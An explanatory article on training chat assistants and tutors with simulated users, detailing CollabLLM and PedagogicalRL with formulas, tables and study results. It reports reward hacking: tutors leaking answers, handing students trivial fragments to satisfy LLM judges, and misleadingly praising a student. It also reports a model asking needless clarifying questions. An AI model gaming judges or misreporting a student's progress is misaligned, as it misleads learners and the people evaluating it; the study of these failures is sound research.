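# Simulated users and simulated students as a source of reward for the later benefit of a reply

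## Why a reply's later benefit is hard to reward, and what a simulator supplies

A user simulator is a computer model that writes the person's side of a conversation. Developers use one to train chat assistants and tutoring software. The assistant and the simulator exchange messages for some turns, with the simulator answering roughly as a user would, and a score for how the conversation ended becomes the training signal. A simulated student is a user simulator that imitates a learner with limited knowledge.

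The aim is to reward delayed benefit, which is the good a reply does after the turn in which the assistant gives it. For example, a hint can help a student with the next day's problem, and asking what the user wants can prevent three rounds of correction. The usual way of training assistants gives little credit for either.

### Rating one reply at a time

That usual way is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators read a conversation up to the user's latest message and rank two or more candidate replies. Developers use the rankings to train a reward model, a network that gives any reply a score, and then train the assistant to produce high-scoring replies more often. Developers usually relate scores to rankings with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that annotators prefer reply A to reply B depends only on A's score minus B's, and equal scores mean even odds.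 The survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) reports that RLHF has made replies substantially better and safer.

The annotator, though, never finds out what the user did with the reply. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that this is why assistants so often pick one reading of an ambiguous request and answer that. In their view, a clarifying question looks incomplete next to a full answer, even when the full answer presumes something the user never said, but they did not measure what annotators were thinking. Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, argue that a rater can hardly know whether answering or asking was better without seeing how the user responds to the question and what the assistant then does with the response. They also mention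 a seller who opens with too high a price, which looks like a mistake when judged as a single turn but may be sensible as part of a bargaining strategy.

In an invented tutoring example, students are stuck on an algebra problem. Raters give 8 out of 10 to a reply with the worked answer and 6 to a reply with a hint. The next day, 30% of the students who got the answer solve a similar problem alone, compared with 45% of those who got the hint. The raters did nothing wrong, since the answer is clearer and more complete than the hint, but an assistant that learns from their ratings will still learn to give answers.

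Adding a conversation's earlier turns to the training data doesn't solve this problem. *Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) describes the common shortcut, in which developers treat everything before the last reply as one long prompt and train only on that reply. The score still leaves out whatever happens after the reply. The earlier turns also come from an older model, so the assistant trains on conversations that its own replies would not have led to.

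### The value of a reply

Reinforcement learning has a standard vocabulary for consequences that arrive late. The assistant under training is a policy, a rule that takes the conversation so far and gives probabilities for the next reply. The reward is the number that training tries to make large. Suppose it arrives once, at the end, and depends on the whole conversation. Then the value of a reply is the final reward one should expect after giving it:

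Q(s, y) = E[ R(finished conversation) | s, y ]

Here s is the conversation so far, y is the reply, R is the reward, and E is the average over possible later turns by both the person and the policy. A reply's value therefore depends on how the person responds and what the policy does next. For example, a clarifying question has no value if the assistant ignores the answer, and a hint has little value for a student who lacks the idea it points to.

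Developers can't compute that average directly, so they estimate it with rollouts. A rollout starts from s and y, runs the conversation to its end and records the reward. Gao and colleagues note that this reward is an unbiased estimate of the value. The reward from one rollout may be far from the value, but the mean over many rollouts converges to it. If two rollouts share a beginning and split at one reply, the difference between their rewards likewise estimates how much better one reply is than the other.

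Comparing the later benefit of two replies requires trying both from the same point in the conversation. This is easy with a language model, which can be given the same transcript again, but impossible with a person. Once a student has read the worked answer, no tutor can give her the hint as though she hadn't. A developer could randomise replies across many students, but would get only one outcome per student, a day later, when training has already changed the policy. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *COLLABLLM*, call repeated sampling from human participants during training costly and impractical, and instead score replies by averaging over simulated continuations.

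The simulator supplies the missing continuations, as many as the computing budget allows. It also shortens the wait for an outcome. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) covers conversations in which the outcome, such as a purchase or a resolved complaint, becomes known only after the customer's next message. A next-day test takes far longer, and developers who use simulated students generally replace it with a test at the end of the conversation. However, rollouts with a simulator give an unbiased estimate only of the reply's value for the simulated user, which may differ from its value for a real one.

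GRPO, one of two training methods that recur in work of this kind, samples several rollouts of the same task and compares each reward with the group's average. It then makes the policy's actions in the better rollouts more likely and those in the worse ones less likely. *One Model, All Roles* (2026) describes a conversational version in which every turn in a rollout gets the same relative score, so a good hint and a clumsy greeting in the same conversation get equal credit. Training can separate their effects only over many rollouts.

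DPO trains on pairs of replies, making the better one more probable relative to the worse without a separate reward model. Wu and colleagues obtain such pairs by ranking candidate replies at each turn by their simulated scores. Pairing replies to the same history also simplifies the mathematics, because the derivation of DPO contains a normalising term that depends on the history and cancels when both replies share it. *Beyond Single-Turn* points out that the term does not cancel when the pair consists of two whole conversations.

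Looking even one exchange ahead seems to help. Zhang and colleagues took search questions that people interpret in different ways and simulated one user for each recorded interpretation to respond to the assistant's clarifying question. They preferred whichever first reply led the most simulated users to the answer they wanted, and broke ties in favor of answering directly so that the assistant would not ask needless questions. Across three base models, this raised F1, a score that combines the share of the system's answers that are right with the share of right answers it finds, by 4–5% over training on ordinary single-reply preferences. The final test also used simulated users, but with a different model from the one used in training, as a precaution against fitting the assistant to one simulator.

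### Reactions and verdicts

A simulator can produce the person's reactions, such as their next message, their attempt at a problem, or their decision to buy or give up. It can also judge how the conversation went. Many projects use the same language model for both, which makes it easy to forget that the two fail in different ways.

Zhang and colleagues separated the user's reaction from the verdict. A model wrote the user's response to the clarifying question, while the verdict was a simple comparison with an answer that a human annotator had recorded. That leaves little room for error in the verdict, so their safeguards concern the reaction. In the final test, the simulator's instructions contained the answer the user wanted. The researchers therefore counted any simulated response that included that answer as a failure, because otherwise an assistant could have scored well after asking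 almost any question.

In the shopping experiments in *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), one language model both played the customers and rated the shopping assistant. When it gave the ratings straight after the advice, training raised satisfaction, but the customers' actual utility, which depended on the product's price and whether it met their requirement, fell below zero. The simulated customers behaved as misled customers would. The problem was that they rated the advice before receiving the product.

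If a simulator's reactions are false, the policy learns to respond to behavior that real people don't show. For example, if simulated students understand everything the first time, a tutor learns to explain once and move on, and even a flawless exam marker at the end will reward it for doing so. Each false turn also becomes part of the context for the next, so the conversation can drift further from what a real person would say. A verdict can be false even when the conversation is entirely lifelike, and it then rewards the wrong thing, such as flattery or length.

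The two kinds of error also need different remedies. People can catch a bad verdict by re-grading stored transcripts. Re-grading will often miss a false reaction, because the transcript may still be coherent, so somebody has to check what real people did at the same point. Until somebody does, either kind of error allows simulator exploitation, in which the policy earns reward through the simulator's mistakes without benefiting real people.

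### Where simulators came from

The idea of simulating users is older than chatbots. In the 1990s engineers wrote the strategies of telephone booking systems by hand (when to ask, when to confirm) and wanted to learn them from data instead. Recordings were not enough, according to Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues (2006) in *A Survey of Statistical User Simulation Techniques*, because a typical collection held about a thousand annotated dialogues, while even trivial tasks had over 100,000 combinations of situation and system action. Some early simulators followed fixed rules. In 1997 Eckert, Levin and Pieraccini proposed a statistical one, the bigram model, which picks the user's next act based on how often it followed the system's last act in the recordings. Such a user may say that he is flying from New York and, one question later, that he is going to New York. Later designs gave the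 simulated user a fixed goal and some memory. By 2007 Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues, in *Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System*, had trained a policy on a simulator, and human subjects completed over 90% of their tasks using that policy. Tutoring researchers worked on simulated students in the same period. VanLehn (1991), in *Two pseudo-students*, proposed machine learners on which designers could test teaching material before using it in class, and SimStudent, a program from 2007, learned explicit problem-solving rules from being tutored.

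Tutoring research also produced knowledge tracing, a running estimate of which skills a student has. *Knowledge Tracing in the ACT Programming Tutor* (Corbett and Anderson, 1992) tested a version in which a student either has or hasn't learned each small rule of programming, and never forgets one. The estimate depends on four probabilities: that the student knew the rule beforehand, that she learns it at a given opportunity, that she guesses right without knowing it, and that she slips despite knowing it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the estimate is 0.50, the guess rate 0.2, the slip rate 0.1 and the learning rate 0.2. A correct step raises the estimate to 0.82 by Bayes' rule, and the chance that she has just learned the rule raises it to about 0.85. After a wrong step, the same two updates give about 0.29. The tutor set further exercises until the estimate for every rule was at least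 0.95.

This is student *modelling* rather than simulation, since it infers a state and produces no behaviour, a distinction that *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) draws. Run forwards, however, the same four numbers generate right and wrong answers, which makes a crude simulated student. In Corbett and Anderson's data on 25 students, predicted and actual accuracy correlated at 0.71 across the steps of the exercises. But among students whom the tutor had brought to "mastery", those who had needed more exercises to get there did worse on the quiz afterwards (a correlation of −0.44), even though the model had estimated their knowledge to be equal.

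Most current work uses prompted simulators, which are general language models instructed to play a user or a student, with no training on human turns. Wu and colleagues give theirs a hidden goal and instruct it to match the style of the user's earlier messages. Such a simulator costs little and can talk about anything, but when it plays an algebra student, it can already do the algebra. Yuan and colleagues call this the competence paradox: a model cannot genuinely unlearn what it learned in training, so its mistakes may be superficial, with expert reasoning underneath, rather than the result of a novice's stable misconceptions.

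A fine-tuned simulator is a language model trained further on what real users or students wrote or answered. This should make it behave more like them, at least where there is plenty of data. But developers want a simulator largely so that the policy can try replies that no earlier system gave, and nobody has yet recorded how people react to those replies. The old statistical models had this problem too. For either kind of language model, fidelity, or how closely it matches real people, means little unless one specifies which behaviour is being compared. For example, a simulator might reproduce how often students make mistakes and still be wrong about what they learn from a hint.

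### Noise and bias in the hint example

Suppose the developer in the stuck-student example replaces the raters with a simulated student. After each reply, the simulated student continues the conversation and attempts a similar problem. In these figures, which are again invented, it succeeds 80% of the time after the worked answer and 60% after the hint, whereas real students succeeded 30% and 45% of the time. The simulator therefore wrongly ranks the worked answer above the hint, as the raters did. Perhaps the model copies the steps from the worked answer, which is still in its context, whereas a real student no longer has the page open a day later.

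The success rate a developer measures with a simulator contains two kinds of error, noise and bias. If the simulator's true success rate is p, the standard error of an estimate from n rollouts is √(p(1−p)/n). This noise is largest at p = 0.5, where the standard error is about 0.18 with 8 rollouts and 0.06 with 64. Bias is the gap between the simulator's true rate and the students' true rate, and more rollouts do not reduce it.

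More rollouts can even make the ranking wrong more often. With 8 rollouts per reply, the hint correctly comes out ahead, by chance, in roughly one comparison in eight. With 64, that happens in less than one in a hundred.

The simulator's bias misleads training when it differs between replies. Suppose the simulated student scored 20 points too high after both replies, with 50% after the answer and 65% after the hint. Training would still favor the hint, because GRPO compares rewards with the group's average and DPO uses only the order within a pair. In the example, the simulated student scores 50 points too high after the answer and 15 after the hint, and this 35-point difference outweighs the hint's real 15-point advantage. The developer therefore needs to know whether the error changes with the reply, which a comparison of simulated and real students' overall scores would not show.

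Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues, in *Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies*, found something very like this in 2005. They fitted three user models to the same 697 recorded travel-booking dialogues and trained a policy on each. Their score gave points for every flight detail the system obtained and confirmed, and took one off for each system action. The best hand-written system had 108.2. The policy from the bigram model scored 129.9 with the bigram model as its user, apparently a clear win, and 62.9 with a more sophisticated user model. Ten times as many training cycles changed nothing in the learned policies, so too little practice was not the explanation. Tested on the bigram model, moreover, all three policies scored about the same, and a developer with only that simulator would have had no warning. (The better user model was still a simulator,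 so 62.9 is not a score with people.)

Swapping one language model for another may not remove the bias either, because different models can share it. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) asked more than 20 models, including GPT-5, to judge how hard exam questions are, and compared their judgements with results from real test-takers. The rank correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, averaged 0.28, ranging from 0.13 on medical licensing questions to 0.41 on SAT mathematics. The stronger models agreed with each other more than with the students, which random error would not produce, and they tended to rate questions as too easy. Averaging each model's judgements over several role-played levels of ability raised the mean correlation only to 0.35. Judging difficulty differs from playing a student, but the models also sat the exams, and even when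 told to act as weak students, they often still solved questions that real students get wrong.

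## CollabLLM: scoring a reply by simulated continuations of the conversation

CollabLLM trains a chat assistant by rewarding each reply based on the next few exchanges with a simulated user. Wu and colleagues presented it in 2025 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, where it won an outstanding paper award. The same prompted simulator plays the user in every simulated conversation.

### From a reply to a reward

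Training starts from an unfinished conversation and a goal that the assistant can't see, such as a particular article that the user wants written. A language model proposes several replies to the user's latest message. For each one, the simulator writes the user's next message, the assistant answers it, and the two carry on for at most w exchanges. A scoring function then rates how the conversation went. The procedure repeats several times from the same reply, and the average score is the multiturn-aware reward, or MR:

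MR(y | s, g) = E[ R(s, y, f | g) ]

Here g is the hidden goal, f is a simulated continuation, and the other symbols mean the same as in the formula for a reply's value, Q(s, y). Wu and colleagues set w to 2 and sampled three continuations per reply, so in practice the reward is the mean of three scores. This mean estimates Q(s, y), but with a simulated user in place of the person and the conversation cut off early. The researchers describe it as an estimate of the reply's causal effect, which is fair if they mean the effect on the simulated user.

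In the first of two training stages, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the candidate replies. The top-ranked ones became examples to imitate, and pairs of higher- and lower-ranked replies became training data for DPO. The researchers then added the top-ranked reply and the simulated user's answer to the conversation, and ranked new candidates at the next turn. This produced about 7,500 turns across document writing, coding and math problems. In the second stage, the model being trained, a version of Meta's open Llama-3.1-8B, took part in the simulations and kept learning from the new rewards. Here the researchers tried both DPO and PPO, an older reinforcement-learning method that makes better-than-expected replies more likely in small steps.

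The simulator was GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, given about two pages of instructions. It was to be vague at first, as a user saving effort would be, to occasionally misspell a word or get a date wrong, to mention preferences, and to end the chat when the goal was met or the assistant couldn't help. In the writing task, the prompt also contained the finished article, with an instruction not to copy from it. The simulated user therefore had a precise goal from the start, whereas many people work out what they want from an article by reading drafts of it.

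The prompt also instructs the simulated user to provide the necessary information whenever the assistant asks for details. Real users sometimes skip such questions or lose patience. A simulator that nearly always answers makes clarifying questions look more useful than they are, without similarly overrating direct answers, which can bias training toward asking questions.

### What the score counts

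The score of a conversation has three parts:

R = S(final answer, reference) − min(λ × tokens, 1) + J

S measures task success against a reference. For documents, S is BLEU, which counts the short word sequences that the assistant's text shares with the original article, so a good article can score low because it uses different words. For code, S is the share of tests the program passes. For math, a language model checks the last answer in the conversation against the correct one.

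The middle term penalizes length. It counts tokens, the word fragments in which language models process text, as a proxy for how much the user has to read and write. The multiplier λ was 0.0001 for documents and 0.0005 for code and math. Because the penalty is capped at 1, it stops growing at 10,000 tokens for documents and at 2,000 for the other two tasks. Documents got the smaller multiplier because their lengths vary so much that many would otherwise reach the cap, beyond which extra words add no penalty. The average math conversation in the final test would be past the cap, since even the most concise model averaged about 2,400 tokens.

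J is an engagement score between 0 and 1 given by an LLM judge, a language model that scores a conversation against written criteria. In the criteria that Wu and colleagues published, the top score goes to an assistant that "asks all relevant questions" and the lowest to one that asks few. A question can therefore earn reward both by leading to a better result and by raising the engagement score. Wu and colleagues write on their project page that asking repeatedly without progress is inefficient because the user's goal remains unmet. The task and length terms discourage such questions, but the judge's score may encourage them.

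The score does not measure what the user learns. In the math task, S evaluates the assistant's last answer, so a hint that lets the user finish alone gets no higher S than a full solution, and may get a lower one if the assistant never states the answer.

### Three continuations for each of two replies

Suppose a user asks for a program that adds up expenses by month, without mentioning the file's date format. Reply A is a complete program that assumes one format. Reply B asks which format the file uses and how to handle missing entries. The figures below are invented, except for λ, which is 0.0005 as in the coding task.

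| Reply and continuation | Task success | Tokens | Length penalty | Engagement | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 1 | 1 | 1,200 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| A, 2 | 0 | 1,600 | 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| A, 3 | 0 | 1,400 | 0.7 | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| B, 1 | 1 | 800 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| B, 2 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| B, 3 | 0 | 1,200 | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 |

The assumption in reply A happens to be right in one continuation. In the other two, the simulated user objects and the corrections don't succeed within two exchanges. Reply B leads to a working program in two continuations. The average scores are 0.13 for A and 1.00 for B, so training makes B's questions more likely.

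Of the 0.87 gap, 0.33 comes from task success, 0.20 from shorter conversations and 0.33 from engagement. These don't add up exactly because of rounding. B would still have scored 0.53 higher if the questions had made no difference to whether the program worked.

Three continuations are also a small sample. If a reply leads to success half the time, an average of three has a standard error of 0.29, nearly as large as the difference in success in the example. In the actual training data, the chosen replies averaged 0.49 on code against 0.21 for the rejected ones, 0.86 against 0.55 on math, and 0.31 against 0.25 on documents. Some of each gap must be luck, because the reply with the highest estimate tends to be one whose estimate is too high. This luck does less harm over thousands of turns, since it doesn't consistently favor one kind of reply.

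Wu and colleagues give a real case of the same pattern. The user wants a Python function that tokenizes a text file, which here means splitting it into words. An ordinary model wrote the function at once, but the code also changed everything to lower case and removed punctuation and common words, which nobody had requested. The simulated user corrected this later, and the final program was still wrong. CollabLLM asked which version of the language library the user had, which tokenizer to use and which errors to handle, and said it would leave the punctuation alone unless told otherwise. The program it then wrote passed every test. (The question about the version was a waste, since the simulated user didn't know and it turned out not to matter.)

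The paper then scored the two opening replies under several reward schemes. An LLM judge of immediate helpfulness preferred the code that looked finished. Task success without look-ahead gave both replies zero, because the code was wrong and the questions contained no code. Adding length and engagement, still without look-ahead, put the questions slightly ahead. Only the look-ahead rewards gave the questions a large lead, especially with two or three simulated exchanges, because by then the conversation contained a correct program.

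### How far ahead to look

Each simulated exchange needs one message from the simulator and one from the assistant. Three continuations of two exchanges take up to 12 generated messages for every candidate reply, before any scoring, and a third exchange would raise that to 18. A shorter window takes less computation but misses more of the benefit. Conversations in the training data averaged about five turns, so a window of two exchanges after the opening reply usually stops before the end and misses the benefit of an early question that helps only in the last turn.

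On the document task, Wu and colleagues compared look-ahead windows of one, two and three exchanges with three rewards that used no look-ahead: a helpfulness judge, task success alone, and the full score computed immediately. The look-ahead rewards did better on document quality, length and engagement, and longer windows generally helped. The researchers chose two exchanges to balance the gain against the computation needed for sampling.

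All six versions scored between 36.5 and 37.3 on BLEU, while engagement ranged from about 0.54 to 0.70 and length from about 1,840 to 2,190 tokens. Look-ahead improved how the conversation went much more than it improved the resulting document, at least as measured by BLEU.

### Results with the simulated user

The main test compared the trained models with the original Llama and with the same Llama prompted to ask clarifying questions and suggest next steps. The table gives results for the version trained with DPO in both stages. Engagement is scored from 0 to 100.

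| Task and measure | Original model | With proactive prompt | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents: BLEU | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Documents: tokens | 2,490 | 2,180 | 2,000 |
| Documents: engagement | 46.0 | 62.0 | 92.0 |
| Code: pass rate (%) | 9.3 | 11.0 | 13.0 |
| Code: tokens | 1,590 | 1,510 | 1,310 |
| Code: engagement | 22.0 | 33.7 | 52.0 |
| Math: correct (%) | 11.0 | 12.5 | 16.5 |
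| Math: tokens | 3,400 | 2,900 | 2,370 |
| Math: engagement | 44.0 | 46.0 | 60.0 |

The version trained with PPO did better on documents (38.5) and code (14.0) and worse on math (13.0). Wu and colleagues summarize the table as 18.5% better task performance than the best baseline, a figure that averages the relative gains over the prompted model. The absolute gains were 1.8 BLEU points on documents, 2 percentage points on code and 4 on math. The trained model solved 33 of 200 math problems and the prompted one solved 25, a difference that chance could fairly easily produce.

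Engagement rose much more, and length fell on every task. Training had rewarded both directly, so these results mainly show that the optimization worked and are weak evidence that anyone would be better off. GPT-4o-mini also simulated the user in both training and testing, so the policy may have learned to deal with users in general or only with GPT-4o-mini. The travel-booking experiments of 2005 had shown that a policy can do well on the simulator it was trained with but badly on a different one.

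The first stage of training used replies from GPT-4o, a stronger model, so some of the gains over the original Llama may also come from imitating it. The comparison of reward schemes is better evidence for the effect of look-ahead itself, and the differences in task success in that comparison were small.

A further test measured whether the model also asks clarifying questions on a new kind of task. Abg-CoQA is a set of short stories with questions, some of them ambiguous. In one story, a child visits the zoo with grandparents, then goes home for dinner and a bedtime story. The question is where "they" went when they left, which could mean when the family left the zoo or when the grandparents left the child. The model should ask for clarification when a question is ambiguous and answer when it is clear. The test scores only this choice, not whether the answer is correct.

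Wu and colleagues tested the model they had trained on code, without further training, on ambiguous and clear questions. It asked for clarification on about 53% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 16% for the original Llama and 15% for GPT-4o. But it answered only 72% of the clear questions directly, compared with 90% for the original Llama, so it asked for unneeded clarification on more than a quarter of them. They report that accuracy on clear questions stayed high and that the average of the two rates rose from 53% to 63%.

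That average gives ambiguous and clear questions equal weight. The model gained 37 points on ambiguous questions and lost 18 on clear ones, so it makes the right choice more often overall only if at least about a third of the questions are ambiguous. If fewer are, the original model would do better, assuming that a needless clarifying question is as bad as a missing one. Users may well mind the needless question less. Still, one would expect this result from a simulator that patiently answers clarifying questions and a judge that rewards them.

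### 201 people writing documents

Wu and colleagues also tested the assistant with people. They recruited 201 participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, and gave each person the original Llama, the version with the proactive prompt, or CollabLLM, without saying which. Each participant was assigned to write a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement, and first picked a topic and made rough notes. They then worked with the assistant for at least eight exchanges, rating the interaction after every three, and finished by rating the document and the whole experience from 1 to 10. Conversations took 28 minutes on average, including breaks, and participants earned $10 for each one.

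People who worked with CollabLLM gave their documents an average rating of 8.50. About 57% of them chose the top band of 9 to 10, compared with 39% of those who used the original model. The headline 17.6% increase in satisfaction matches the difference between these two shares, so it is a difference in percentage points, not a rise in the average rating. CollabLLM users also took 10.4% less time than users of the original model and 15.6% less than users of the prompted one. Ratings of the original model fell later in the conversation, while ratings of the other two rose.

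The percentages imply roughly 60 people per group for these two assistants. At that size, a gap of 17.6 points has a standard error of about nine points, so the advantage is probably real but its size is very uncertain. In a post for Microsoft, Wu and colleagues report smaller margins over the better of the two baselines on each measure: 0.12 points for the document, 0.14 points for the interaction, and 129 seconds saved. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of one point, a difference of 0.12 between two groups of 60 could easily arise by chance. The saving of about two minutes would be a more meaningful benefit, if it is real.

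The comments fit the numbers reasonably well. One participant complained that the original model "just agreed with me on pretty much everything", and another that the prompted model kept asking the same questions. Users praised CollabLLM for asking questions that made them think of new things. They also found it bland at times, had to work harder to make the text personal, and in one case had to repeat information they had already given. One wanted help with a recent sporting event that the model had no information about.

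Two features of the design favored an assistant that asks questions. First, the instructions told participants to share their notes gradually and to make a genuine effort with the assistant, for example by answering its questions. Under these rules, real people behaved rather like the simulator, which also starts out vague and answers when asked. Second, participants had to complete at least eight exchanges, so no one could stop early. If a good question at the start would have saved three rounds of correction, the participant had to fill those rounds with something else, and the saving could show up only as less time per exchange.

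The study measured ratings and time. Only the participants who wrote the documents judged them, and nobody checked whether the participants understood their subject better afterwards or could write the next piece with less help. This may not matter to someone who just needs a blog post, but it leaves the method without evidence of benefits that outlast the conversation. A later experiment casts some doubt on the shorter-term benefits too. In the user study in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026), an assistant trained with a prompted simulator won only 50.6% of comparisons against its own starting model.

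### What later systems changed

Other developers can now run CollabLLM with little work. The documentation for verl, an open-source training library, includes a *Recipe* that gives the steps, using commercial models as the simulator and, optionally, as the judge. Researchers who build on CollabLLM have mostly kept the simulated conversations and changed the simulated user or how credit is assigned to a reply.

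*From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) treats CollabLLM as a baseline that learns from fixed conversation logs. It trains its own policy in live conversations with a simulator further trained to behave more like a user. Its description of CollabLLM fits the first stage of CollabLLM's training better than the second, in which CollabLLM's policy took part in the simulations.

Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) removed the separate judge in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*. They fine-tuned a simulator on real users' messages and on ratings that another model had inferred from those conversations. Before writing the user's next message, the simulator rates the assistant's last reply from 1 to 5, and the reward is the average rating over the conversation. Assistants trained this way did about as well as those trained with a separate judge, with less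 than half the computation. Each rating is of the reply just given, so a reply gets credit for later turns only through the average.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction*, use CollabLLM's document and math tasks, but they rely on a learned estimate of what each turn contributed instead of sampling several continuations for every reply. They play each conversation through to the end, score the outcome, and train a second model to divide the credit among the turns. A turn's share depends on how much more probable the turn is under this second model than under a fixed reference model, and they train the second model until the shares add up to a good prediction of the outcome. In one math conversation, most of the credit soon went to the opening reply, which had cleared up an ambiguity in the problem. They call the math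 task tutoring, but they still reward a correct final answer, whether or not the student could have found it alone.

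## PedagogicalRL: rewarding a tutor for what a simulated student solves afterwards

*From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues, EMNLP 2025) presents PedagogicalRL, which trains a mathematics tutor on how well a simulated student does after the lesson. The tutor and the student discuss a problem, the student then attempts it alone, and the share of correct attempts becomes the tutor's reward. Because the tutor can raise this reward by giving away the answer, the method adds a penalty for doing so. In CollabLLM's math task, the score depended instead on the assistant's last answer.

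### From a tutoring conversation to a reward

The tutor was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, and the student was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which did not change during training. Each of the 10,000 training problems had a single numerical answer, and the student had solved each one in 1% to 60% of 64 attempts. On average, the student was right 25% of the time and the tutor 66%. The tutor received each problem without its solution, so it was liable to be wrong on about a third of them.

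Using a weak model as the student partly avoids the competence paradox, because Llama doesn't have to pretend it can't solve a hard problem. Its prompt tells it to act like a student, let the teacher guide it and expect a test at the end. Its errors are real failures, but simulated students still may not hold misconceptions the way human learners do.

Half the conversations open with the student's attempt at a solution and half with a message from the tutor. Each conversation runs until the tutor ends it or it reaches 16 turns. The student model then answers the problem eight times, and the share of correct answers is the post-dialogue solve rate, r_sol.

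LLM judges also read the whole conversation. They look for answer leakage, in which the tutor gives away the solution instead of helping the student reach it. Their instructions extend this to a tutor who works through the key steps without involving the student. They also check for unhelpful conduct, such as long lectures or doing most of the talking. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model gives two verdicts on each of these, and the conversation passes only if all four are favorable. If it passes, r_ped is 1, and otherwise it is 0. The reward is

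r = r_sol + (r_ped − 1) × λ

A conversation that passes therefore earns its solve rate, and one that fails earns its solve rate minus the penalty λ. (Small extra terms reward correct formatting and ending the conversation early, and punish messages that run past the length limit.)

Suppose a leaking conversation has a solve rate of 0.75 and a clean one has 0.50. With λ = 0, their rewards are equal to their solve rates, so training favors the leaking conversation. With λ = 0.75, the leaking conversation's reward drops to 0, so training favors the clean one. The table adds two more invented conversations about the same problem.

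| Conversation | Solve rate | Reward at λ = 0 | At λ = 0.75 | At λ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, leaks | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 | −0.50 |
| B, leaks | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.00 | −0.75 |
| C, clean | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| D, clean | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A leaking conversation earns a higher reward than a clean one only if its solve rate is higher by more than λ. Solve rates can't differ by more than 1, so when λ is above 1, a leaking conversation always earns less.

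Raising λ further does still change what the tutor learns. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained with GRPO on groups of eight conversations per problem. Standard GRPO divides each reward's difference from the group average by the group's standard deviation. In the table, C beats D by 1.4 standard deviations at λ = 0.75 but by only 0.5 at λ = 1.5. The large penalty increases the standard deviation, so most of the training signal reflects the judges' approval and less of it reflects whether the student can solve the problem.

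The penalty also has no effect when every conversation in a group fails. Subtracting the same λ from all eight rewards leaves the differences between them unchanged, so training favors whichever leak helped the student most. PedagogicalRL also tests a "hard" version in which any failed conversation earns −λ, whatever its solve rate. This removes the problem because eight failures then earn equal rewards and provide no training signal.

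A test of eight answers is noisy. B and C differ by two correct answers, which is about one standard error.

### More solved problems or fewer leaks

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues tested the tutors on 500 new problems with the same student model. A model from a different family, Google's Gemma3-27B, decided which conversations leaked, in case a tutor had only learned to satisfy the judge used in training. The middle column gives the student's solve rate after the conversation minus its solve rate before.

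| Tutor | Rise in solve rate (points) | Conversations with leakage (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained, λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5 |
| Trained, λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1 |
| Trained, λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6 |
| Trained, λ = 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4 |
| Trained, λ = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1 |
| Trained, λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4 |
| Untrained Qwen2.5-7B | 11.3 | 29.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 38.7 | 61.0 |
| GPT-4o | 33.1 | 35.2 |
| LearnLM 2.0 Flash | 4.3 | 0.9 |
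| LearnLM 1.5 Pro | 1.5 | 2.6 |

Without a penalty, the tutor leaked the answer in nine conversations out of ten, despite instructions never to reveal it. A penalty of λ = 0.5 removed most of the leakage and lowered the solve rate by only about five points. Above 0.5, the pattern is uneven. The tutor with λ = 1.25 did better on both measures than the one with λ = 1.0, which suggests that neighboring settings differ partly by chance.

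Every tutor trained with a penalty beat the untrained model on both measures. The solve-rate reward also increased the gain in solve rate. When the researchers trained the hard version on the judges' verdicts alone, leakage fell to 3.4%, but the solve rate rose by only 7.6 points. With the solve-rate reward, it rose by 12.6 points, or 20.5 if the tutor could plan its replies in private notes.

LearnLM, Google's family of models specialized for teaching, rarely leaked answers but also did little to help the simulated student, Llama, solve problems. The small trained tutor helped it more. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues suggest that LearnLM may avoid leaking so strictly that it fails students who need more direct guidance. However, their own tutors had trained with this student, while LearnLM had not, and questioning that suits people may not help a small language model. LearnLM 2.0 did better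 on the only independent measure of teaching, an automatic quality score that was not used in training. It scored 6.8, compared with 4.4 for the tutor with λ = 1.5 and −2.8 for the one with λ = 0.

Tutors trained with a low penalty also learned shortcuts that didn't involve stating the answer. They would do the work themselves and leave the student a fragment such as "2+3=?". The student does only that one addition, but because it produces the final number, the transcript looks a little like guided discovery.

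A stronger penalty didn't eliminate this behavior, judging by a conversation with the λ = 0.75 tutor that the researchers present as an example of good teaching. In the problem, someone means to press a calculator's x² key but presses √x and gets 9, and the student has to find the result they should have gotten. The tutor got the student to work out that the original number was 81. It then announced that the correct answer was 81, added that "we're not giving the answer away", and asked the student for the answer. The student said 81, and the tutor praised the student for figuring it out alone. The correct answer is 81², or 6,561. A student who repeats 81 in the test scores zero, so the mathematical error would at least have lowered the solve rate. The judges might well have missed it, since their instructions concern teaching style and don't include the right answer.

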